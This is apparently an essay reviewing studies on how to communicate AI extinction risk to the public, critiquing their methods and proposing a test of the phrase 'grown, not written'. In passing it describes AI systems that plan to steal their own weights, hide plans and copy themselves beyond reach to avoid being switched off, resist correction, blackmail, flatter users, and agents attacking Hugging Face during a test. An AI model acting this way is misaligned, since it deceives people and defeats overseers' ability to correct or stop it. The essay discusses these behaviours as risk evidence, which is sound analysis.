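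Concern rose after both kinds of story, but it rose more after stories about a single victim than after those that used statistics. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it could still be small. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence that the stories raise concern at all, because everyone read about some harm from AI, and some of the overall increase may have come from asking people the same question twice.

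Participants also found the victim stories more vivid, and the researchers attributed the extra concern to their vividness. That is plausible, but readers who were upset for some other reason might also have called the stories vivid.

The most effective story was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only one set in the future; the others came from news reports. This is encouraging for communicators who worry about catastrophes that haven't happened yet and so have no real victims to describe. But a reader can learn from such a story how horrible a nerve agent is without learning how likely AI is to help someone make one.

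Vividness may also affect how close a danger feels more than it affects what people think about the danger. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments on long-term risks, including satellite failure. Participants who worked with an AI to imagine how the risk would affect their own lives felt closer to it than those who read an expert's description, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. A gap of that size means that the average participant who worked with the AI felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the description. The effect on attitudes was less reliable.

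### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risks. On average, they spent about three minutes on it. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

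These percentages are much weaker evidence than they look. Wilson asked readers how the text had changed their minds, which suggests to them that it should have. He didn't ask for their views before they read it, and he had no comparison group that read something else. Twenty of the readers were his friends and family, who by his account had heard months of talk about AI risk.

Wilson also cites an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as confirmation that short texts can produce a moderate shift in concern. But Cohen's f measures how much the four groups differed from one another. It would have been zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same amount, however large.

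The texts covered expert warnings, AI's tendency to pursue goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradually losing control. The story raised concern the most, with an average score of 1.88, and the text about goals the least, with 1.24. With about 25 readers per text, equally effective texts would produce differences at least this large by chance about 18% of the time.

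If the ranking is real, the text about goals persuaded readers the least, even though it explained the most. It covers roughly steps 3 and 4 of the full argument. Wilson had found this explanation effective in conversation with people who said that AI is just a machine without desires. Perhaps it works better when the listener has just raised that doubt. The text also says that humans assign AI systems their goals, so it could leave a reader more worried about AI but also more convinced that people write its goals.

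### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Johanna ran a much better experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three said that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

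The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about 27 and 6 people. The share who rated the risk as extremely low was a third of the share in the control group. So one article can change how many people hold strong views, although over 90% of its readers still chose a rating below the highest.

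All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one did slightly better than the others, but chance could explain the difference. Its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

The study used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing may have affected the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. When no real effect exists, about one in 20 comparisons will still pass the usual test of significance, on average. The result about risk is more reliable than most because it appeared in every measure of existential risk.

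### Essays, and a month to forget them

Years before ChatGPT, the blogger Scott Alexander ran the *AI Persuasion Experiment* on Slate Star Codex. Unlike the other studies, it had a delayed follow-up. He invited his readers to take part, especially those who thought AI risk was stupid, and assigned them one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation.

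Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of each of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but no essay was clearly more persuasive than the others. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

Alexander also asked how likely individual claims were to be true. The average rating rose from 6.4 to 6.8 for a superintelligent AI turning hostile, from 6.8 to 7.1 for a hostile one defeating humans, and from 5.7 to 5.9 for human-level AI arriving before 2100. He had expected essays that emphasised different parts of the argument to change different answers, but he found little sign of this. He suspected that people who become more worried in general raise their answers to everything. If so, a higher rating for a claim doesn't show that the reader has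 understood the argument for it.

Lyle Cantor said his essay was about a fifth as long as the others. It was only slightly less persuasive at first, but it lost an unusual amount of its effect over the month. Alexander attributed the drop to noise, and some readers had complained that the essay was dry, so this is only weak evidence that the effects of short texts fade faster.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Only about 2% of the participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% already knew it fairly well. They also read the essays before chatbots were widely used. Readers today might be more receptive, or might already have heard most of the arguments.

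### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey responses from audience members before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. Soares then took questions for 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys.

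The 89 participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares converted each range to its midpoint, so the median could only move in jumps. If 44 of the 89 had already chosen 60% or more, one more person doing so would have raised the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people picked the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

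People who said they had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who said they had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

But respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Someone whose mind had just changed might decide in hindsight that they had known very little, which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were. Alexander's results only weakly support the pattern. His less informed readers became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for readers overall, and he didn't consider this much of a difference.

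The newcomers at Harvard also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign of clarity. Perhaps it was, but people can also leave a good talk feeling that they understand a subject much better than they do. The survey had no questions that required them to explain any of the arguments.

This was also an unusual audience. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was 50%, ten times what AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably explains part of the gap. Part of it is surely also because people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to attend a talk about it.

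### Why did AI experts barely move?

Short readings had much less effect on the 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. They rated nine statements, including one about whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, before and after reading a brief text. Depending on their group, they read Stuart Russell on alignment, an old warning about several technologies, a vivid account of AI in the near future, or an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

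This doesn't show that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 of them continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Their answers varied so much that comparing two groups of this size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but could still easily miss an effect as small as the one Alexander found.

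Some experts readily objected to the text. One said it extrapolated naively from a graph, and another said it offered drama instead of evidence. Most people at a public lecture are less likely to think of such objections, or to trust them if they do.

Being new to the safety arguments evidently isn't enough to make people change their minds. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind step 4. But they already knew about AI and may have had settled views about what it is. They had also answered an email and read for a few minutes, whereas the Harvard audience chose to spend an hour with Soares. Nobody can tell from these two studies how much of the contrast is due to expertise.

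### How studies overstate persuasion

Self-selection limits whom a result applies to. Alexander's method of assigning essays gives a fair comparison among people who volunteered to read about AI risk for a blogger they liked. It provides little evidence about people who would never click on such an essay, and most of the public is probably closer to that group.

Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much the Harvard audience's estimates would have changed without Soares' arguments. The audience spent an hour thinking about a question that many of them had just answered in a few seconds, and some might have revised their answers whatever the speaker said. A second audience could have heard a critic of the book for the same length of time. If its estimates had also risen, Soares' arguments couldn't account for the whole increase.

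Readers' wish to please the researcher is harder to correct for. Suppose an essay raises concern by 0.2 points, and readers report another 0.3 because they can see what the researcher hopes to find. A survey before and after the essay will show an increase of 0.5. A comparison with a placebo essay about simulations will also show 0.5, because the placebo's readers can't tell which answer the researcher wants. To remove the 0.3, the researcher needs a control text whose readers feel the same pressure.

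One of Alexander's readers wondered whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result, since participants might have raised their answers out of politeness. Alexander had asked half the participants for their views only after they read, so that they would have no earlier answer to raise. Their answers were much the same as the others'. But this doesn't rule out politeness, because people can give an agreeable answer without remembering an earlier one.

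Measuring beliefs right after people read a message also makes it look more effective, because the text is still fresh and nobody has yet argued with it. Even Alexander's follow-up may overstate the effect, because only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. The average gain had fallen from 0.5 points to about 0.3 by then. If the people who didn't return had lost the whole effect, the average for everyone would have been about 0.2.

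### Did anyone learn how AI works?

No published experiment seems to have tested the phrase "grown, not written" separately from other explanations of AI. The claim that it helps people understand AI is based on the experience of those who use the phrase.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, came closest to testing understanding. In the pilot survey for its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five single-sentence definitions, and rated the statements again. All the definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Participants' answers improved, although only 21% said their understanding had changed.

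Everyone in the pilot saw a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The statements are also a poor test of the belief that "grown, not written" is supposed to correct. One was that AI searches for patterns in data, which participants had just read. Another was that AI is "a computer process designed by humans", and someone who thinks programmers wrote every rule would agree with that.

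FrameWorks then ran three larger surveys with 7,867 Americans in total, this time including people who read no message. Explaining how people are involved in making AI reduced the belief that it doesn't need humans. But a definition alone didn't teach people that AI can be biased, even though bias follows easily from learning patterns in biased data. Readers needed that step explained. This is discouraging for communicators who hope that people told AI is "grown" will work out by themselves that "its goals may differ."

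The definition also seemed to reassure some participants in focus groups and interviews who had feared that AI could take over. It describes AI as finding patterns in data and not being conscious as humans are. The FrameWorks Institute recommends this wording partly for its reassuring effect, because the institute considers it a misconception that AI is an intelligent being that threatens humanity's existence.

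Saying that an AI is "grown, not written" or that it "finds patterns in data" doesn't establish whether it is dangerous. MIRI's definition of goal-oriented behaviour doesn't require consciousness. If the first explanation makes people more worried and the second makes them less worried, they are drawing conclusions that the explanations don't support.

### A test of "grown, not written"

A researcher could compare these explanations by randomly assigning 1,800 adults to read one of three texts, each about 40 words long:

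- **Grown:** "AI is grown, not written. Engineers don't type in rules for what a chatbot should say. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the chatbot does well in training, and nobody can fully explain how the finished system works."
- **Patterns:** "AI finds patterns in large amounts of data. People choose the data, design the process and test the results. When somebody asks a chatbot a question, it uses the patterns it has learned to produce an answer, one piece at a time."
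- **Control:** A description of how many people use chatbots and what they use them for, with nothing about how chatbots work.

The patterns text leaves out FrameWorks' remark about consciousness because that remark could reassure people without explaining anything. All three texts are about AI, so their readers should feel similar pressure to give a helpful answer. The survey shouldn't ask for opinions before people read the texts, because that would reveal its purpose, and random assignment makes the groups similar enough without those questions.

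After reading, participants would say how a chatbot learned to write, using the question from the poll that Mishra reanalysed. They would also need a question that the texts don't answer directly. For example, they could be told that a chatbot has threatened a user and asked how its makers would normally try to prevent a repeat. Someone who understood the first text should choose retraining and testing over finding and deleting the faulty line of code.

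Other questions would check for mistakes that the metaphor might cause, such as believing that AI is alive, that companies have no control over how it behaves, or that researchers can't see anything inside it. The survey would measure concern and support for particular policies separately, so that a frightened reader with the wrong idea doesn't count as a success for education.

A month later, participants would answer the same questions in a survey with a different title, mixed with questions about other subjects. In the original poll, 39% knew how a chatbot learned to write. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 49%, the researcher needs about 380 people per group at the follow-up. If a third drop out, as in Alexander's experiment, each group should start with about 600. The sample should include many older people, because Mishra reports that they were more likely to think programmers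 had written the rules.

A fourth group could read the first text with "trained, not written" in place of "grown, not written". If these readers learned as much and were less likely to think AI is alive, communicators should stop using the garden metaphor.

Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 online participants, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, both rounds of the test with the three original groups would cost less than $5,000, though a longer questionnaire would cost more. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend twenty times as much on media projects every month.

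The phrase might teach people how AI works without making them more worried, which would make it useful for teaching but less useful to some campaigners. If it raised concern but just as many people still believed that programmers write the rules, people would be reacting to the sound of "grown" rather than to the fact it is supposed to convey.

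## What does a listener miss when the full argument is left out?

Someone who fully understands "grown, not written" has learned only step 2 of the five steps in the full argument. Other framings help with other steps. In the table, "yes" means a framing gives the listener a reason to accept a step, or at least a way to picture it, and "no" means the listener has to supply the step without help.

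| Framing | 1. Companies may build AI more capable than people | 2. Its behaviour comes from training | 3. Its goals may differ from the intended ones | 4. It could resist correction | 5. No reliable remedy exists, and companies compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grown, not written" | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evolution and contraception | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Apes and humans | No | No | No | Partly | No |
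| A country of geniuses | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| The 22-word extinction statement | No | No | No | No | No |
| The Hugging Face incident | No | No | Yes, on a small scale | Partly | Partly |

The extinction statement gets a "no" in every column because it gives only the conclusion. Listeners can accept it if they trust the signatories, but it gives them no reasoning to examine if they don't.

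A speaker with two minutes could tell the evolution story and then the ape story, which would cover most of steps 2 to 4. Hardly any framing helps with step 5. The Hugging Face story shows that a leading company failed to contain its own agents, but it doesn't explain why that company and its competitors carry on. This gap is serious because nobody can judge a proposed remedy without some idea of why the existing ones aren't enough.

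### One listener's arithmetic

The listener has to fill in much of the argument herself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that companies build very capable AI, a 0.2 chance that it has the wrong goals if they do, and a 0.2 chance that nobody can stop it if it has the wrong goals. Her estimate of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02.

The listener put the probability of wrong goals at 0.2 because she assumed that engineers type the goals in. When someone tells her that AI is grown, not written, she raises that figure to 0.6, and her overall estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. The phrase removed her reason for choosing 0.2 but gave her no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.3, so she guessed.

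Next she hears that gorillas are at the mercy of a more intelligent species. She raises the chance that nobody can stop the AI to 0.6 as well, and gets 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, nine times the figure she started with.

Because the numbers multiply, how much a framing seems to raise a listener's estimate depends on what she has already heard. "Grown, not written" added 4 percentage points here. If she had heard about the gorillas first, her estimate would already have been 0.06, and "grown, not written" would have added 12 points. A test that tries each framing only on people who have heard no others could therefore underrate one that works best after another.

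Then a friend asks her why people wouldn't just switch the AI off. The gorilla comparison doesn't help her answer, because gorillas never had a way to switch humans off. She lowers the chance that nobody can stop the AI back to 0.2, and her estimate falls to 0.06, where it was before she heard the comparison.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the friend three answers in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page of their book's online supplement. The most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres, and companies don't like to turn off a source of revenue. When companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, for example that the test was contrived. And an AI smarter than people would have good reason to hide its plans until it had copies running somewhere its makers couldn't reach, perhaps on stolen computers or in another country's data centre.

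The first two answers are about what companies are willing to do, so a law or a bad enough scare could change them. The answer about hiding is stronger, because neither company noticed the Hugging Face attack at first, and people won't switch off something they haven't noticed. But this answer also assumes an AI can keep a secret from people who are looking for it, which is part of what the friend doubts. A listener who knew all this might settle on 0.4, for a total of 0.12. That is less alarming than 0.18, but the listener should still believe it after someone else brings up the off switch.

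### When, what to do, and what would change her mind

A listener can't infer timing from "grown, not written", because it was as true of the image-recognition networks that Olah's group analyzed years ago as it is of current chatbots. For that, she needs evidence on the pace of progress. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI can do tasks that take a person one hour. If that length doubles every year, in three years AI will manage eight-hour tasks, a full working day. If it doubles every four months, AI will manage 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. A listener who knows only the slogan can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. If progress is exponential, her guess will probably be too low, given the bias that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes.

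Knowing some technical facts doesn't settle the matter either. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another page of the supplement, points out that current language models have only about 1% as many weights as a human brain has synapses (connections between neurons). Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes it easier to see why AI won't stay at its present level, but it is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many weights it takes to match one synapse. The same page mentions a fact that points the other way. With the standard design, an AI needs about a hundred times the computation to consider ten times as much text at once. Unless somebody finds a clever way around this, a company can't get an AI that handles projects ten times as large just by spending ten times as much.

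Timing matters a great deal to people who aren't persuaded. Rethink Priorities found that people who rejected the CAIS statement because they thought AI was not yet a threat often said other problems deserved priority, and many argued that those problems were more imminent. Some of them might accept every step of the argument and still rank AI well below other problems.

The listener also has no way to choose a remedy. Testing, interpretability research and a halt are all reasonable responses to something that people have grown and can't fully read. Amodei and MIRI, for example, agree that AI is grown but want very different policies. Testing may be enough if an AI behaves in use as it does in tests. If it doesn't, researchers need to look inside it and need time to learn how. A halt makes most sense if neither method will be ready before the systems become dangerous. Which of these conditions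 holds depends on steps 3 to 5 and on the pace of progress, which the slogan leaves out.

Researchers face this choice too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind is using interpretability to look for gaps between the reasoning a model gives and its internal state. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people working on it as on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. They also warn in the supplement that reading what an AI is thinking doesn't automatically let anyone change it.

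Someone who favours a halt needs still more detail. A treaty could restrict training while allowing companies to run the models they already have, because training and running a model are separate phases in current AI. Yudkowsky and Soares caution that this is only how AI works now, and that a new algorithm could end the separation. The treaty would then need new terms.

People who can't choose a remedy may leave the choice to the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) polled Americans and found that those who scored low on knowledge of AI were concerned but lukewarm about safe development, and were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance. Those who scored high wanted heavy regulation. People who only claimed to be experts had views similar to those of the low scorers. The institute campaigns for regulation, and a poll can't show that knowing more about AI caused people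 to want heavy regulation.

A listener who knows only the slogan may also misread new evidence. On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began calling itself MechaHitler. Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to show how knowing that AI is grown helps a listener. She can see that the makers may have caused this by accident while pushing the model in some other direction. But she may then assume that every mishap is an accident, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that some involve both deliberate choices and unexpected effects.

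The slogan is even less useful when the news is good. Jan Leike reported that blackmail and similar behaviour had almost disappeared from Anthropic's newer models. A listener who knows only that AI is grown can't tell how this affects the risk, because the newer models are grown too. If she knew the steps, she would recognise it as evidence about step 3 and might cut her figure for wrong goals from 0.6 to 0.4, which would lower her overall estimate from 0.18 to 0.12. She would also know to ask whether the improvement will last as models become more capable.

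Finally, she can't see where experts disagree. Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Experts can give the same overall probability for different reasons. One might put the chance of very capable AI at 0.9, the chance that its goals are wrong at 0.25, and the chance that nobody can stop it at 0.8. Another might say 0.3, 0.75 and 0.8. Both arrive at 0.18, but the first thinks alignment will probably go well, while the second thinks it will probably fail if anyone builds very capable AI.

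A listener who hears only "experts are worried" or "experts disagree" misses what the experts disagree about. The AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gave different answers when asked for the public's top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said that people rule it out as impossible. Another said that current methods don't lead to general AI at all. A third objected to the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI and not from slow harms to society, such as inequality and fake news.

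### What do people mishear?

A listener may also fill in the missing steps wrongly. She might take "grown" to mean that AI is alive or conscious, imagine a villain from a film, or conclude that disaster is certain. No study seems to have measured how often people misread these framings, so the evidence is indirect.

The best evidence on how people already think of AI comes from *From tools to thieves*, for which Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like". They sorted nearly 12,000 answers into 20 groups. Plants and other growing lifeforms made up only 2%, and that share didn't clearly change over the period. Tools and brains made up 10% each. Few people, then, think of AI as a living thing without prompting, but this doesn't show what they would think after a speaker told them it was grown.

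One answer in the lifeform group compared AI to a tree of knowledge because it is "continuously growing and expanding intelligence", which suggests a misreading that communicators seem to have overlooked. This person meant that AI keeps accumulating knowledge, which has little to do with how training sets the weights. A database can grow in that sense too. In Mishra's data, 21% of Americans thought a chatbot follows a script of prewritten responses, and "grown, not written" contradicts that belief. But a much larger group thought it looks up answers in a database, and they could agree with the phrase without learning anything from it.

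People don't generally believe that current AI is conscious. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that some AI already had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel or perceive anything, and a 30% chance that one would by 2034. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an earlier study in which two-thirds of participants thought ChatGPT had at least some possibility of being conscious, but the median rating was only 16 out of 100. It also reports that when a chatbot claimed to be sentient, average ratings rose only from 9.5 to 15.1. If a chatbot's own claim has so little effect, the word "grown" probably has little effect too.

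Many people connect consciousness with danger. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that stories about AI mix sentience with autonomy, the ability to act independently. A listener who can't separate them may reason that since AI isn't conscious, it can't be a threat. About 5% of the people who told Rethink Priorities why they rejected the CAIS statement (about 17 people) similarly said that AI couldn't cause harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. Some of them will have meant only that it wasn't sophisticated.

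In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Not necessarily" and call it a separate topic, which their book doesn't discuss. They guess that present AIs probably aren't conscious. They observe that a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs, and they expect a superintelligence to work without consciousness in the same way. A speaker could address the misreading in half a sentence ("it doesn't need to be conscious"), and the evidence suggests that this is worth including.

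Many people blame film villains for the public's fear of AI, but there isn't much data to support them. *Responsible science communication can be a catalyst for trust in technology*, an article by staff of the consultancy EY, criticizes portrayals like *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* for encouraging people to see extinction as the main risk from AI, but doesn't measure how many people hold that view. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes two speakers who blame the public's fear on a century of fiction about robot takeovers. Their argument shows how some people explain the fear, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

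When the speaker leaves out step 3, listeners may take the AI's motive from films. *Terminator* came up when Engagious's focus groups talked about the danger. Even an expert in the survey on disagreement described the risk they considered less pressing as "evil AI destroying humanity", although the full argument doesn't require the AI to be evil. In Cheng and colleagues' data, by contrast, every group of metaphors except thieves portrayed AI as friendly on average, and the 8% that were about robots included harmless ones as well as the Terminator. But those people were explaining how AI works, not how it might kill anyone.

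Of the possible misreadings, there is the least evidence that listeners conclude disaster is certain. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can give that impression, especially if the listener forgets the "if". But Americans polled after the CAIS statement gave a median estimate of 15% for the chance of extinction by 2100, and even the Harvard audience in Kestin and Soares's survey averaged only 57% after the event. Communicators are much more likely to meet people who think the chance is close to zero than people who think disaster is certain.

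### Taking it on trust

A defender of slogans can say that this is too much to ask of listeners. People finish a course of antibiotics without knowing how bacteria evolve, and they would be foolish to wait until they understood. Nobody has time to check the reasoning behind everything they believe, so they rely on others to do it.

Even people who work on AI policy may be unable to explain how the technology works. Yudkowsky describes a conference in Washington where two people asked him to explain transformers, the design behind current language models. After he started, they admitted that they were AI programmers who had been asking everyone there the same question. He was the first who could answer it. This worried him. He doesn't think every policy specialist needs to know the mathematics, but he would feel better if at least one in a group of several dozen did.

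Trusting experts works well for antibiotics because doctors largely agree and have a long record of cures. Experts on AI risk have no such agreement, and nobody has a record of predicting what superintelligence does, so a listener who decides to trust the experts still has to choose which ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an expert who knows something outsiders don't can usually point to the formula or experiment that the outsiders are missing. The two writers can't recall a case in which experts claimed that their knowledge was entirely inaccessible to technically literate outsiders and turned out to be right. So if someone from an AI company says that all will be well, a listener can test the claim by asking what makes them so sure. The answer may be weaker than she expects. For example, the paper that introduced SwiGLU, a component of some language models, credits "divine benevolence"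 for its success and offers no explanation for why it works.

The test applies equally to people who predict catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, admit that they didn't calculate their figure for how much less researchers understand AI than Deep Blue's engineers understood Deep Blue. A listener who asks what makes them so sure will get a long argument with many contestable steps, and she will need to know what those steps are.

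### From a sentence to the full argument

A short framing is better defended as the start of a longer explanation. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the shortest version of its argument, and chapter titles such as *Grown, Not Crafted* and *We'd Lose* are short framings of particular steps. According to *Resources for Introduction*, the book covers the whole core argument by itself. MIRI's communications team assembled the online pages, which answer further questions and objections and aren't meant to be read from end to end. Huntington mentions in a medical journal's review of the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the printed chapters include QR links. Readers who have a doubt can therefore use their phones to look for an answer at once.

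The chapters also match the five steps quite well. Chapter 1 covers whether machines can become smarter than people, and chapter 2 explains how AI is grown. Alignment is discussed from chapter 4 onward. Chapter 6 is about how an AI could beat humanity, and chapter 11 is about how companies hope to align superintelligence and whether they are ready. Someone who gets stuck on the off switch can go straight to the page about it without rereading how training works.

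But *Resources for Chapter 2* doesn't explain in what sense AIs are "grown", which a newcomer who has heard the slogan is likely to want to know. The page begins with a list of questions that it leaves to the book, a $30 hardcover, and this question is the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote the argument at every level of detail, so a reader who goes deeper mostly gets more from the same side. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours offers a better mix of further reading on *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the companion page to its video about the book. The page links to the supplement and MIRI's own introduction, then to critics, including MacAskill's review and the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A viewer who follows both sets of links can at least find out what the dispute is about.

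Most people will never follow the links. Suppose that one in ten goes on from each layer to the next. Of 100,000 people who hear the sentence, 10,000 will read the paragraph and 1,000 the full argument, so 90,000 will know only the sentence. It therefore has to be accurate without the rest. One candidate is:

> AI is grown, not written, so its makers can't simply type in the goals they want it to have.

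The second half stops "grown" from meaning that AI is alive or keeps expanding, and it points towards step 3 without claiming that the goals will be bad. For those who ask why that matters, the next layer is a paragraph:

> An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until an AI does well in training, and researchers can explain only part of the result. The AI may have picked up goals that nobody intended. For example, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing people can learn to flatter them. That is a nuisance in a chatbot, but companies are trying to build AI more capable than people. Such an AI could resist correction because it would get further towards its goals if nobody stopped it. It wouldn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. No one has a reliable way to prevent this yet, and companies are competing to build such an AI first. Experts disagree about how likely a disaster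 is.

This framing takes less than a minute to read aloud and touches on all five steps, but it gives no dates and hardly any evidence. The full argument has to add those, along with the objections and some idea of what would change a reasonable person's mind.

| Step | A reason to accept it | A reason to doubt it | News to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies may build AI more capable than people | AI has gone from board games to conversation and software | Practice is slow where mistakes do harm, as with self-driving cars | How long a job AI can finish without help |
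| 2. Its behaviour comes from training | Training sets the weights, and no person does | Developers choose the data and the score, and write the code around the model | Whether researchers learn to read and edit a whole model |
| 3. Its goals may differ from the intended ones | Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which nobody had asked for | The differences may be trivial, and retraining has removed some | Whether repairs hold in situations that nobody trained for |
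| 4. It could resist correction | Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off | An AI may also care about things that rule out resistance, and people start with most of the resources | An AI that hides from its developers outside a test |
| 5. No reliable remedy exists, and companies compete | Auditing is getting harder as models improve | Progress may be smooth enough for developers to learn from failures | Whether audits catch faults before release, and whether any rule binds every competitor |

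A speaker can put this table on a web page without mentioning it in conversation. When the friend asks about the off switch, the listener can look at step 4, see that the friend has a point, and find the reply.

A layered explanation works only if its short and long versions are consistent. If the one-sentence version is that everyone will die, and the paragraph-long version is that experts disagree, people who read on will be the first to notice that the sentence was overstated.
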